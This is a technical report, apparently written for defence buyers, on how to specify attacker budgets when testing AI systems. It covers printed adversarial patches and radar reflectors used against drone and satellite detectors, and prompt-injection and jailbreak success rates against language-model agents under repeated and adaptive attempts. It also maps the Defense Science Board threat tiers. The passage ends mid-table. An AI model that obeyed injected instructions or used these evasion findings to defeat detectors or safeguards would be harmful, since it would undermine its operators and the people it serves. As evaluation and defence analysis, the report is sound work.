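The *RobustBench* leaderboard accepts only models whose gradients are generally not zero, which use no randomness and which do not run an optimisation for each input. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues say that defences outside these rules often make gradient attacks harder without making the model much more robust. DRIFT would be excluded because its filters are random, so a buyer who is offered a defence of that kind cannot rely on a standard score and has to pay for attacks designed against it.

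## Physical limits: printed patches and radar reflectors

An enemy on the ground can only change what is in front of the camera, for example by fixing a printed pattern, known as an adversarial patch, to a vehicle's roof. Such a patch is limited by its size, materials, distance from the camera and viewing angle rather than by ε.

### RAND's drone trial

Alongside their classifier experiment, Zhang and colleagues tested printed patches outdoors, driving a Jeep around a remote desert property while a drone filmed it from heights of up to 400 feet (122 metres). *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), a technical paper on the same trial, describes 22 videos, mostly shot from 400 feet. The main patches were 4-foot (1.2-metre) squares of matte paper, which the team fixed to the Jeep or laid along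 its route.

RAND trained three versions of Faster R-CNN, a widely used object detector, on different sets of overhead pictures, and gave the attacker complete knowledge of each version. An object detector draws a box around each object in a picture and labels it. The team first pasted patches digitally into each detector's own test pictures. The table gives two scores out of 100 for the larger patches. Average recall falls when the detector misses objects, and average precision falls when it misses objects or reports things that are not there. The random patch is noise of the same size.

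| Training pictures | Precision, no patch | Precision, random patch | Precision, adversarial patch | Recall, no patch | Recall, adversarial patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | 5 | 3 | 2 | 12 | 3 |
| Cars seen from aircraft | 45 | 27 | 0 | 62 | 1 |
| A Humvee seen from a drone | 71 | 71 | 2 | 77 | 73 |

Zhang and colleagues report that the digital patches reduced detection rates to nearly zero. Precision did fall that far, but the third detector still found the Humvee almost as often as before. Its precision fell because the patch set off many false detections. A buyer who worries about hidden vehicles should therefore ask for recall as well as precision.

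The printed patches did much worse. Zhang and colleagues report that at about 100 feet the patches made the detectors split the Jeep into two objects, and that above that height they had no effect. Hartnett and colleagues could not find a single frame in which a patch worked as intended. The two accounts apply different standards, since a split box is a disturbance, but the operator can still see that something is there.

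The researchers suspect that the patches failed because of their scale. Close-up phone photographs of the printed patches still set off false detections, so the printing had not ruined them. Digital patches pasted into the desert footage also worked, so the scenery did not cause the failure. Each pixel in the satellite images covers 30 centimetres of ground, so a patch 160 pixels wide represents a pattern 48 metres across, and RAND printed it at about a fortieth of that size. In one digital example, shrinking the patch to 89.5 percent of its size cancelled the attack. The usual remedy is to vary the patch's size at random while designing it. RAND tried this on only one patch, varying it between half and double size, and saw no improvement, but a fortieth is far outside that range.

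Zhang and colleagues call the trial a best case for the attacker. That was true of the attacker's knowledge, but the attack was a poor way to hide a Jeep because it rewarded errors of any kind, including false detections. Hartnett and colleagues concede that a working patch on the Jeep would have replaced one detection with several others in the same place.

### Height, angle and resolution

A patch can work only if the camera records its pattern. When the camera points straight down, the number of pixels across the patch is

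n = s · f / h

where s is the patch's width, h the camera's height and f its focal length measured in pixels. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, simulated a camera much like that of a small commercial drone, with f at 711. A 2-metre patch spans 71 pixels from 20 metres up, 36 from 40 metres and 24 from 60 metres. Doubling the height leaves a quarter of the pixels, so RAND's patch lost fifteen-sixteenths of them between 100 and 400 feet. Any detail smaller than a pixel blurs into its surroundings.

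A drone off to one side is farther away at the same height, and it also sees a flat roof foreshortened. If θ is the angle from the vertical, the patch covers roughly

N = (s · f / h)² · cos³ θ

pixels in all. At 60 degrees, cos θ is one half, so only an eighth of the pixels remain.

Specifying height is of little use unless the buyer also specifies the camera. RAND suggests that against distant surveillance aircraft, an enemy might need patches the size of football fields. With the trial's own camera, a patch would have to be 1,000 feet wide to fill as many pixels from 25,000 feet as the 4-foot patch filled from 100 feet. With a lens 100 times as long, it would need to be only 10 feet wide. The width of ground that one pixel covers, h/f, is therefore a more useful figure than height. A sharper camera only partly helps the defender, because it shows the patch more clearly as well as the vehicle.

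### Later trials from the air

Shrestha and colleagues tested a 2-metre roof decal on simulated vehicles. The attacker had the parameters of the target model, a segmentation model that marks the pixels belonging to a vehicle. An attack succeeded if the marked area no longer matched the vehicle well enough to count as a detection. These are the results for views from almost directly overhead.

| Height | Attack success rate |
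|---|---|
| 19–30 m | 69.1% |
| 30–40 m | 18.2% |
| 40–50 m | 6.7% |
| 50–63 m | 3.6% |

The same model with the same decal would fail a 20 percent limit below 30 metres and pass above it, though each row is based on only 55 to 68 pictures. Across all heights, the rate also fell as the angle increased, from 28.9 percent within 10 degrees of the vertical to zero beyond 60 degrees.

This decline agrees with RAND's, as do the results for object detectors. Against four of them, the optimised decals succeeded at most 2.6 percentage points more often than an ordinary decal of the same size. On one detector, the rates were 5.3 percent for the optimised decal and 4.9 percent for the ordinary one. Without an ordinary decal for comparison, a tester would attribute errors to the optimised pattern that any object on the roof would cause.

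The researchers also printed small decals, put them on two die-cast model vehicles and photographed them from distances equivalent to heights of 21 to 49 metres. None of the 21 attacks at those distances succeeded. The only success came from closer than the range they had simulated.

An older trial contradicts RAND's 100-foot limit. Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, fixed printed patches to three cars and filmed them from above. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, report the same physical results, credited to the earlier paper, so the two papers count as one trial. The roof patches measured 1.19 by 0.84 metres, slightly smaller than RAND's. From about 40 metres (131 feet), they cut the detector's average score for the car to between 20 and 34 percent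 of normal. From about 60 metres (197 feet), the scores fell to 21, 51 and 75 percent of normal, depending on the car and the light.

These ratios compare the detector's score with the patch to its normal score, so they are not attack success rates. Suppose a detector reports a car when its score is at least 0.5, and the normal score is 0.9. A ratio of 25 percent lowers the score to about 0.23, and the detector misses the car. A ratio of 75 percent lowers it only to about 0.68, and the detector still reports the car. Even so, the patches clearly had an effect well above 100 feet. Woo and Lee describe the method as targeting the vehicle's score directly and allowing for random changes in size, rotation and brightness, which RAND's patches mostly did not do. A buyer should therefore treat 100 feet as the limit of RAND's patches and camera, not as a safe altitude.

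The comparison of positions also shows the risk of relying on digital tests. In those tests, strips laid around the car lowered scores by 85.5 percent on average, compared with 72.6 percent for the roof patch. Once printed, the strips did worse than the roof patch, probably because small errors in placement and changes in viewpoint matter more for a pattern that surrounds the car.

### One frame or a whole pass

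A drone's video gives the detector many chances to find a vehicle. Zhang and colleagues imagine a patch that succeeds on 99 percent of frames. At 30 frames a second, the detector still identifies the vehicle once in every 100 frames on average, which is once every

100 / 30 = 3.3 seconds

They consider this enough for a good algorithm to track the vehicle. The calculation assumes, as they state in a note, that errors in different frames are independent. The chance that the patch hides the vehicle throughout a 10-second pass is then 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent.

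Neighbouring frames are a thirtieth of a second apart and look almost the same, so the patch's failures probably come in runs of consecutive frames. The table keeps the 99 percent rate and changes only how the failures are spread.

| Pattern of failures | Chance of staying hidden for 10 seconds |
|---|---|
| Independent from frame to frame | 5% |
| One-second bursts, one every 100 seconds | 89% |
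| Every frame of 1 pass in 100, and no others | 99% |

Clustering of the attack's failures can also help the defender. If the system reports a vehicle only after three detections in a row, independent failures would produce such a run about once every nine hours, while a one-second burst of failures would produce one immediately.

The trials suggest that clustering does occur. In Du and colleagues' trial, the patch worked much better on the blue car than on the grey and white ones. In Shrestha and colleagues' test on model vehicles, the 21 pictures came from only seven camera positions, and one position accounted for nearly all of the fall in the detector's confidence.

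This affects how much a successful defence proves. With no successful attacks in n independent trials, the 95 percent upper limit on the true success rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For 21 trials that is 13.3 percent, the figure Shrestha and colleagues give. If only the seven positions count as independent, the limit rises to about 35 percent, and the test no longer shows that the detector meets a 20 percent requirement. To show that, a tester would need 14 independent trials with no successful attacks.

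The attacker's goal also changes the calculation. A patch meant to hide a tank must work for most or all of the pass, but one meant to get a bus reported as a tank may need to work for only one frame. If the patch on the bus works on 1 percent of frames, independently, and the system reacts to single frames, it causes at least one false report in 95 percent of 10-second passes.

*FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025) shows how far the two measures can differ in practice. The team attacked drones that follow a person, usually from within 20 metres. Such a drone holds its distance by keeping the box that its software draws around the person in the camera image at a constant size. The attacker opens a printed umbrella and points it at the drone. The pattern makes the box shrink, and the drone flies closer to compensate.

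On recorded video, the attack scored an average of 53.6 percent per frame. In real flights against a drone whose tracking model the attacker knew, it brought the drone close enough to catch, disrupt or crash every time. The per-frame score is lower partly because it averages over many thresholds, some far stricter than the attack needs. A pattern that halved the tracking box in every frame would score only about 50 percent. In flight, each success also brings the drone nearer and makes the pattern larger in the next frame, which recorded video cannot reproduce. Xie and colleagues also captured or crashed commercial drones without inside knowledge of their models.

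The umbrella attack is therefore evidence against any general claim that physical attacks on drones are impractical. It does not refute RAND's claim about surveillance from hundreds of feet up, because the drones were close and the attacker could turn the pattern to face them.

### Radar reflectors

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) sends out pulses from a moving aircraft or satellite, by day or night, and combines the echoes into a picture. A printed pattern does not fool it, so the enemy has to change the echoes. The simplest way is to use corner reflectors, each made of three metal plates set at right angles, which send the pulses back towards the radar. RAND notes that a reflector one foot wide shows up as a spot bright enough to obscure nearby objects.

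Zhang and colleagues trained a detector to find and name ten kinds of military vehicle in SAR pictures, then added simulated reflections.

| Condition | Average precision |
|---|---|
| No reflectors | 57% |
| A reflector at the centre of each vehicle | 32% |
| Reflectors at random places in the scene | 57% |
| A reflector at the centre of each vehicle, after retraining | 56% |

RAND concludes that reflectors are a poor tactic, since retraining the detector removes their effect and the bright spots attract attention. But the retrained detector was tested with a reflector in the same position as in its training data. An enemy who notices that the reflectors have stopped working can move them or add more, and RAND expects that large enough ones could obscure a scene completely. The buyer has to decide whether the attacker in the test may change tactics after the detector is retrained.

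A more careful attacker would also use the model to choose the reflectors' positions. *SAIPAS* (Lemeire, Law and colleagues, 2025) simulated this against a classifier that identifies the vehicle in a SAR image. Earlier simulated attacks assumed that the attacker knew the radar's viewing direction, but this one does not. A corner reflector returns a strong echo over an arc of about 90 degrees, so four facing different ways can cover the full circle. A search then finds the positions and tilts that most increase the classifier's loss, averaged over many viewing directions. With four reflectors and full knowledge of the classifier, the attack succeeded 69.1 percent of the time.

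That rate is far above a 20 percent limit, but it does not directly contradict RAND's figures. The classifier only had to name a vehicle already centred in the picture, so an error did not mean that the vehicle was hidden. RAND's detector also had to find the vehicle, and average precision cannot be converted into an attack success rate. Both studies are simulations, and Lemeire and colleagues report that nobody has yet demonstrated a physical attack on SAR recognition, so the evidence for reflectors is weaker than for printed patches. Because reflectors are cheap and portable, a buyer could ask for a field trial.

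### A budget in physical units

For physical attacks, the buyer has to replace ε with several quantities.

| Quantity | Printed patch | Radar reflectors |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Area, and share of the visible vehicle covered | Number and width |
| Position | Roof, sides or nearby ground | Distance from the vehicle, and direction faced |
| Range | Height, and ground covered by one pixel | Resolution of the radar picture |
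| Angle | Degrees from the vertical | Degrees from the vertical, and compass direction |
| Materials | Inks and surface | Shape and material of the plates |
| Placement time | Time to fix the patch before the drone arrives | Time to set out and aim the reflectors |
| Unit of success | Frame or whole pass | Single picture or whole pass |

The patch's share of the vehicle matters because the same patch can have opposite effects on different vehicles. Shrestha and colleagues' 2-metre decal hid part of a pickup from the segmentation model. On a box truck, where the decal covered only about 18 percent of the roof, the model marked more of the truck than it had without the decal, because it had missed much of the plain surface.

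Restricting a decal to colours a printer can reproduce does not always weaken the attack. The researchers printed and scanned a chart of 216 colours and found the printed versions about 46 percent less vivid than the originals. Designing the decal for the printer's real colours, instead of an idealised palette, raised its average success rate on one segmentation model from 10.6 to 14.7 percent and lowered it on another from 55.3 to 43.4 percent. Testers should therefore use the inks the enemy is likely to have.

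An enemy who can prepare a parked vehicle overnight has more time to set up an attack than one who has just heard a drone. RAND argues that patches large enough to work at long range suit only stationary or semi-permanent targets. At shorter range, the cars in the 2021 trial carried roof patches while moving, and a person can open an umbrella in seconds.

The contract should also state whether one pattern must work for the whole pass. When Shrestha and colleagues designed a separate printable decal for each of 24 pictures, every attack succeeded. A single decal designed for all vehicles and views succeeded on 41.7 percent of the same pictures. A test that computes a new patch for every frame is realistic only if the attacker can change the pattern on the vehicle's roof 30 times a second.

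For a vehicle detector on a drone, the buyer might allow one flat printed panel of up to 2 square metres, covering no more than half the roof and fixed in place before the flight. The drone would fly at 30 to 120 metres and view the vehicle from within 45 degrees of the vertical, with each pixel covering no more than 5 centimetres of ground. The attack would succeed if the system never reported the vehicle during a 10-second pass, and the 20 percent limit would apply to passes, not individual frames.

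## Repeated attempts and time allowed: tests of language models

For attacks on a language model, the buyer has to limit the number of tries and the time the attacker has to make them. Neither ε nor the area of a printed panel is a useful limit, because an enemy who plants a document for the model to read writes the whole text, and can reverse its meaning by changing one word or replace every word without changing the meaning. A language model also chooses its words partly at random, so an input that fails once may work the next time, as Chouldechova and colleagues showed by repeating requests to Llama 2.

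The Pentagon offers its staff commercial language models through a portal called GenAI.mil. ChatGPT and Grok joined Google's Gemini there on August 31, 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). The military version of ChatGPT can handle controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret (Oliverio, 2026, *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform*). By late September, the portal had drawn more than 2 million users in a single week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). A task force was already using it to streamline work for the 82nd Airborne Division and the XVIII Airborne Corps (Collins, 2026, *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon’s AI Transformation*).

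A jailbreak is an attack in which the user tries to make the model do something its developer has forbidden. In a prompt injection, an outsider hides instructions in material the model reads, such as an email or a web page. Prompt injection is the more obvious route for a foreign enemy, who has no account on the portal but can send the model things to read. It is most dangerous when the model is an agent, meaning that it can use tools to do things like send messages or change files.

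### From one try to many

When k independent tries each work with probability p, the chance of at least one success is, as before,

1 − (1 − p)^k

With p at 1 percent, the attacker succeeds 9.6 percent of the time within 10 tries and 63 percent within 100.

These figures assume that every target is equally weak. In tests of agents, a target is usually a scenario, which pairs a task for the agent with something the attacker wants it to do. Suppose that each attempt succeeds 10 percent of the time in one scenario out of ten and never succeeds in the other nine. The average success rate is again 1 percent per attempt, but more attempts help the attacker much less.

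| Tries | Every scenario falls 1% of the time | One scenario in ten falls 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 6.5% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 10% |

A buyer who has only an average single-try success rate cannot tell how often an attacker will succeed after repeated tries. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives an average success rate of 3.77 percent for injections that reach OpenAI's GPT-5.6 through tools and outside content. At one extreme, if injections always succeed in the same few scenarios and never in the others, the rate after 100 tries is still 3.77 percent. At the other, if all scenarios are equally weak, it is about 98 percent.

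Measurements on an older model, Claude Opus 4.5, lie between these extremes. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong injections succeeded 4.7 percent of the time with one try, 33.6 percent with ten and 63 percent with a hundred. Starting from 4.7 percent, the formula predicts 38 percent after ten tries, which is fairly close, and 99 percent after a hundred, which is far too high. A model with two kinds of target fits much better. If each try has a 7.5 percent chance of success against 63 percent of the targets and no chance against the rest, the predicted rates are 4.7, 34 and 63 percent. Other mixtures would fit too, and some of the targets that withstood a hundred tries might not withstand a thousand. The buyer has to measure the success rate at the number of tries that matters, because nobody can calculate it reliably from the single-try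 rate.

### Results for a late-2026 model

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, which reports the company's tests of the model, gives both the share of injection attempts that worked and the number of scenarios in which at least one worked. For the tests of coding and of operating a computer screen, the security company Gray Swan supplied an automated attacker that refines its injections by trial and error. Gray Swan had trained the attacker used in the coding tests on the same scenarios against earlier Claude models. For the browsing test, Anthropic used injections that had worked on an older model, Claude Opus 4.7.

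| Test | Tries per scenario | Tries that worked, safeguards off | Scenarios that fell, safeguards off | Tries that worked, safeguards on | Scenarios that fell, safeguards on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, original attacker | 200 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 200 | 56.87% | 38 of 40 | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
| Operating a screen | 200 | 0.07% | 2 of 14 | 0.07% | 2 of 14 |
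| Browsing the web | 10 | 2.64% | 10 of 110 | 0% | 0 of 110 |

The safeguards here are software that checks incoming material for injected instructions before the model acts on it. In the browsing test, another filter blocked dangerous actions.

With safeguards on, the stronger coding attacker succeeded on 12.80 percent of tries, which is within a 20 percent limit, but it defeated 90 percent of the scenarios, far above that limit. Both figures are attack success rates, so a contractor can quote the lower one if the contract does not set an attempt budget. The safeguards cut this attacker's success rate per try by more than three quarters, which is a large benefit against an enemy who gets one chance. Against an enemy with 200 chances, they prevented defeat in only two of the 40 scenarios.

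The scenarios also differed in difficulty, as they had for Opus 4.5. If they had all been equally weak, 200 independent tries with a 2.05 percent chance of success each should have defeated about 98 percent of them, but the original attacker defeated 45 percent.

A stronger attacker can change which model looks safer. With safeguards off, the original attacker succeeded on 2.68 percent of tries against another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5, so a buyer would have preferred Opus 5 to Fable 5.1. The stronger attacker succeeded on 90.93 percent of tries against Opus 5 and 56.87 percent against Fable 5.1.

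Fable 5.1 did far better on a benchmark with 37 scenarios and a fixed set of 1,804 injections, which Gray Swan selected from attacks that people had submitted in public competitions. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), who included staff from British and American government AI institutes, describe one such competition. On the benchmark, an attacker's chance of success against Fable 5.1 was 0.1 percent with one try, 0.7 percent with ten and 1.0 percent with fifteen. With fifteen tries, the chance was 9.2 percent against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another company, and between 24 and 53 percent against most others.

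In the benchmark's coding scenarios, the rate against Fable 5.1 was only 0.3 percent after fifteen tries. The larger number of tries cannot account for the 31 scenarios out of 40 that fell in the other coding test. Even if the 0.3 percent had kept growing in proportion to the number of tries, it would have reached only

0.3% × 200 / 15 = 4%

The rest of the gap must come from differences in the attacker and the scenarios. The benchmark reuses injections written for other models, while the automated attacker had trained on the same scenarios used in the test. Anthropic warns that fixed collections of attacks can give a false sense of security.

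Results also vary with the kind of work the agent does. VentureBeat reports on tests of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. In a constrained coding environment, no attack succeeded in 200 tries. When the model operated a screen, the attack worked 17.8 percent of the time on a single try, and by the 200th try the rate was 78.6 percent without safeguards and 57.1 percent with them. Fable 5.1, by contrast, was more vulnerable when coding than when operating a screen. The attackers and scenarios may have differed, so the figures do not measure progress between the two models. The variation across tasks still gives a buyer reason to test an agent on the tasks it will perform in service.

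### Which model answered

Most of the failures recorded for Fable 5.1 in the coding tests came from an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. A filter for cyberattack content redirects some requests to Opus 4.8, which handled 95 percent of the requests that received a valid response in the test with the original attacker. The stronger attacker succeeded on none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The failures still count for a buyer, because the user receives the whole system's output. A military version with different filters could have a very different attack success rate, so the acceptance test must use the configuration that the contractor will deliver.

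The same issue came up in a dispute over a claimed jailbreak of an earlier model, Fable 5. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic examined the researcher's examples and concluded that Fable 5 had not produced some of the outputs and that the others contained only general information from public sources. A contract can prevent such disputes by stating whether answers from a backup model count and what a successful answer must contain.

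### Attackers who adapt

The formula for k tries treats the hundredth try as no better than the first, but a competent attacker learns from failures. Suppose the chance of success starts at 1 percent and doubles with each try. After five tries the attacker has succeeded with probability

1 − 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.96 × 0.92 × 0.84 = 28%

compared with 4.9 percent if the chance had stayed at 1 percent.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections using adaptive attacks, which use feedback from the defended system to improve the next attempt. Most of the defences had reported attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of them.

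Defences of very different designs failed. Two that add instructions to help the model keep to the user's task had let through as few as 1 percent of a fixed set of injections, but failed more than 95 percent of the time against an automated search. The failure rate of MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, rose from 2 to 96 percent. Of four separate filters, three failed more than 90 percent of the time and the best, PIGuard, failed 71 percent of the time. The search had access to the filters' confidence scores, which an attacker outside the system normally would not have.

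Knowledge of the defence still helped an adaptive attacker. The MELON defence relies partly on a test that the attacker is not supposed to know about. The search succeeded 95 percent of the time with that knowledge and 76 percent without it, which is still far above a 20 percent limit.

Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition in which more than 500 people attacked defended agents for $20,000 in prizes. The participants defeated all 40 challenges. On selected scenarios and defences, the automated search succeeded 69 percent of the time, while the participants as a group succeeded 100 percent of the time.

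This is good evidence that testing with software alone can miss weaknesses, but it does not show that a typical person beats the software. A scenario counted as defeated if any participant succeeded, so one program was compared with many people, who together had many more chances. The participants could also watch the agent's reasoning and actions as it worked, whereas someone who emails a document to a headquarters would see neither. The results of Gray Swan's stronger version suggest that automated attackers have also improved since 2025. A buyer should still include people in the test, and should state how many take part and what they can see.

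Researchers disagree about how large the attacker's budget should be. Nasr and colleagues assume ample computing power because they want to know whether a defence works at all. In their view, a defence that can be broken by a cluster of graphics processors running for a day offers no real security. Anthropic calls its 200-try tests "deliberately permissive", since real attackers usually do not know the exact target system and risk detection with each try. Assuming an unlimited attacker is useful for rejecting defences that only look strong, but a contract limit needs a budget the enemy could plausibly have, because an attacker with unlimited tries would defeat almost any system.

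### What counts as a try

An enemy can practise elsewhere before approaching the real target. The browsing test imitates this. Its injections came from work on Opus 4.7, and some still succeeded against Fable 5.1 with the safeguards off. Anyone can practise on the civilian version of a commercial model, much as someone attacking an image classifier practises on a surrogate model. A budget of ten tries against the military system is therefore of little use unless the contract also specifies how much practice the attacker has had.

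The number of readers matters too. Anthropic points out that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes and compromise every agent that follows its instructions. Suppose an injection works on one reading in a thousand. If 1,000 agents read the email and their responses are independent, the chance that at least one obeys is

1 − 0.999^1,000 = 63%

The attacker wrote one email, but agents read it 1,000 times, and each reading was an attempt. Real responses would be less independent than this example assumes, because every agent reads the same words, but on a portal with 2 million weekly users the number of readings could be very large. The attempt budget should therefore count readings by an agent rather than documents sent.

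Alarms can reduce the number of tries an enemy gets, as they can for query-based attacks on classifiers. If the safeguards flag an injection and operators block its source, the attack may end long before the 200th try. The contract can specify that the count of tries stops after a stated number of alarms, provided that someone will respond to those alarms in service.

### Hours and money

Attempts are easy to count for software, but hours are often a better unit for people, since one person may submit fifty quick variations while another spends a day on a single text. The competition's results cannot be used to set a figure in hours, because Nasr and colleagues did not set out to measure how hard each defence was to break. The organisers paid an average of $500 in prize money per challenge, which does not show how much the attackers spent. If each of 500 participants had worked for four hours,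 the total would have been 2,000 hours, or 50 per challenge.

A buyer can get a proper measure by having testers record how long they take to achieve the first successful attack in each scenario. Suppose a team spends up to 40 hours on each of ten scenarios. It succeeds in eight, after 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, 20 and 36 hours, and fails in the other two.

| Hours allowed per scenario | Attack success rate |
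|---|---|
| 2 | 20% |
| 4 | 30% |
| 8 | 50% |
| 40 | 80% |

The system just meets a 20 percent limit against an attacker with two hours but fails it against one with four. Reporting only the average time to first success, 11 hours, would hide this difference, as average query counts do for classifiers. The contract also has to specify the size of the team. Forty people working for one hour and one person working for 40 hours both use 40 person-hours, but only the single attacker has time to learn from a long series of failures.

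Practising an automated attack can cost little. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists prices of $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written (a token is a word or part of one). If an agent reads 50,000 tokens and writes 2,000 on each try, a try costs 48 cents and 200 tries cost $96. The attacker also has to pay for the program that writes the injections and for any skilled people who direct it. Even so, a small group could easily afford 200 practice tries per scenario, let alone a state.

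The time between releases also limits an attacker. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on November 9, 2026, ten weeks after it published the test results for Fable 5.1. If a military system adopts commercial releases as they come out, an enemy may have only weeks to study each version. The buyer's test results go out of date just as fast, so the contract should require a new acceptance test whenever the contractor changes the model or its safeguards.

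## The Defense Science Board's six threat tiers

A contract can require that a system "must resist a Tier IV attacker" in one line, whereas setting out the attacker's knowledge, queries, perturbation budget, attempts and hours takes a page or more. The tiers come from *Resilient Military Systems and the Advanced Cyber Threat* (2013), a report by the Defense Science Board, a committee that gives the Pentagon independent advice. In 2011 the Deputy Secretary of Defense asked the Board how to keep military systems working under cyberattack and how to measure their resilience. The Board's task force heard more than 50 briefings over 18 months and sorted attackers into six tiers by skill and resources.

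The Board used "cyber" for every digital system the department relies on, including weapons, so the term covers a drone's vehicle detector. But the Board was thinking of break-ins, theft and sabotage, and altering an image to fool a classifier is a different kind of attack.

### What separates one tier from the next

The tiers differ mainly in how attackers get vulnerabilities, the flaws that let someone break into a system or misuse it. Attackers in Tiers I and II use flaws that are already known. Those in Tiers III and IV find new ones, and those in Tiers V and VI create flaws in otherwise well-protected systems.

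| Tier | Who they are | What they can do | The Board's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | People who rely on others for code, delivery and planning | Use known attacks | Malicious email from an unknown sender |
| II | More experienced people | Write their own tools for publicly known flaws | Malicious email that seems to come from someone the victim knows |
| III | Criminals who steal data to sell | Find and use unknown malicious code, and hide it deep in an operating system | None |
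| IV | Well-funded teams of professionals, criminal or state | Discover new flaws and write attacks for them | The Flame virus |
| V | States | Tamper with commercial products during design, manufacture or supply | Modified hardware (Tiers V–VI) |
| VI | States | Combine cyberattacks with spies, physical access and military force, in many operations at once | Modified hardware (Tiers V–VI) |

The Board's main example of modified hardware is a Soviet operation that American officials called GUNMAN. Between 1976 and 1984, sixteen IBM typewriters with an altered metal bar inside reached the US embassy in Moscow and the mission in Leningrad. The bar looked normal but transmitted nearly every keystroke to a nearby listening post. The Americans learned of it only through a tip from another country's intelligence service. Even with the tip, about 25 engineers working six days a week needed X-rays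 and several months to find the device. Typing on the machines would not have exposed it, because they typed normally.

The Board's diagram of the tiers also gives each one a nominal entry price. Attackers in the top two tiers can invest billions of dollars and years of work. At the bottom, anyone could buy an attack toolkit on web forums or the black market for $40 to $4,000. The diagram narrows towards the top because a vast number of people can operate in Tiers I and II, but only a few states can operate in Tiers V and VI.

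The tier definitions are loose for a contract. They mix skill and money with the attacker's employer and motive, so a small state team with Tier III skills that doesn't sell what it steals has no obvious place. The Board's table also puts people who write their own tools for known flaws in Tier II, but the Board describes them elsewhere as part of the middle level. This inconsistency hardly matters in a strategy paper, but a contractor whose system fails against such a person could dispute which tier the attacker belongs to.

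### The Board's three cautions

The Board warns that strong attackers use the simplest method that works. They hide among low-level attacks and save their best techniques for targets that need them. An attack that uses Tier I methods is therefore poor evidence that the attacker belongs to Tier I.

A Tier VI test therefore has to include everything a Tier I attacker could do, and a picture counts as defeated if any of the methods works on it. If a contractor took "Tier VI" to mean only elaborate methods, a system could pass a limit of 20 percent of pictures defeated, even though a real Tier VI attacker would exceed that limit by using simple methods as well.

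States may also lend their capabilities to proxies, such as criminal groups, which gives middle-tier organisations access to higher-tier methods. Attacks on AI are unusually easy to lend. A state laboratory can spend months refining a pattern against a stolen model, then send a militia the image file to print and tape to a truck. A buyer who chose the tier based only on who is likely to display the pattern would underestimate the attack.

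Scale is one of the main differences between Tiers V and VI. With enough time, an attacker using Tier VI methods could get into almost any target, but each operation is slow and expensive. Unlike a Tier V attacker, a Tier VI attacker has the money, people and equipment to run many operations at once.

An enemy's size matters less once it has a working attack on an AI model. If every drone in a fleet runs the same vehicle detector, one stolen copy lets the enemy prepare patterns against all of them. A larger organisation still has an advantage if the fleet uses many different models, because it can steal or compromise several at once.

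### Metrics and affordability

The Board looked in industry, universities and government for metrics that directly determine or predict a system's cyber security or resilience, and found none. It proposed measuring the department's work instead, starting with simple counts of security audits and moving on to the time needed to repair a known flaw, detect an intruder or recover a lost system. It expected two years of data to be enough to begin comparing designs, and warned that badly defined metrics could do as much harm as having none.

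The buyer of an image classifier has the advantage that testers can run a stated attack on thousands of pictures and count the failures to measure resistance to it directly. But the Board's definitions don't specify an attack to run, so testers can't measure whether a classifier "resists Tier IV". Some of the Board's process measures would still help. For example, a buyer who knows how long it takes to notice the theft of a model and replace it in every drone also knows the most time an enemy could have to use the stolen copy.

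The Board's clearest evidence came from Pentagon red teams, which play the enemy in exercises. They always got into the department's networks using Tier I and II methods, and often caused so much disruption that organisers had to restart the exercise without the intrusion. A successful attack proves that a system is vulnerable to that tier, but an unsuccessful one is much weaker evidence that the system is secure, because another team with the same resources might have tried something else.

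The Board recommended a different response at each level:

- **Tiers I and II.** Good defences can work if the department carries them out properly.
- **Tiers III and IV.** Repairing known flaws is not enough, so the department must also limit the damage from a successful attack.
- **Tiers V and VI.** A complete defence is impossible, so the department must also deter attackers by threatening retaliation.

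The Defense Science Board co-chair's covering memo described protecting every military system against the most advanced attackers as "neither feasible nor affordable". The Board instead proposed protecting a small part of the force, such as 20 aircraft chosen by tail number from a fleet of hundreds and kept apart from the rest. Even so, it expected protecting the nuclear deterrent and these selected conventional forces to cost more than $500 million a year.

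The argument about cost also applies to AI. A buyer who demanded resistance to the strongest attacker in every contract would pay for it even in systems no enemy would bother to attack that way, and might still not get it. At an ε of 8/255, even the best public CIFAR-10 model on the RobustBench leaderboard fails to meet the 20 percent limit against an attacker who has its parameters.

Setting aside 20 drones takes more care than setting aside 20 aircraft, because if the protected drones run the same classifier as the rest of the fleet, an enemy may obtain it by capturing an ordinary drone. The protected drones need a separately trained model, and even that gives limited protection. In RAND's experiment, attacks prepared on a surrogate model still worked about three quarters of the time, even though its training data and architecture differed from the target's.

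### Grading an AI attacker by tier

The Board's definitions do not mention machine learning, so the entries below are inferences from what each tier can do to ordinary computer systems.

| Tier | Knowledge of the model | Access | Queries | Perturbation | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Whatever is public, including the parameters of openly released models | Systems with known flaws | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
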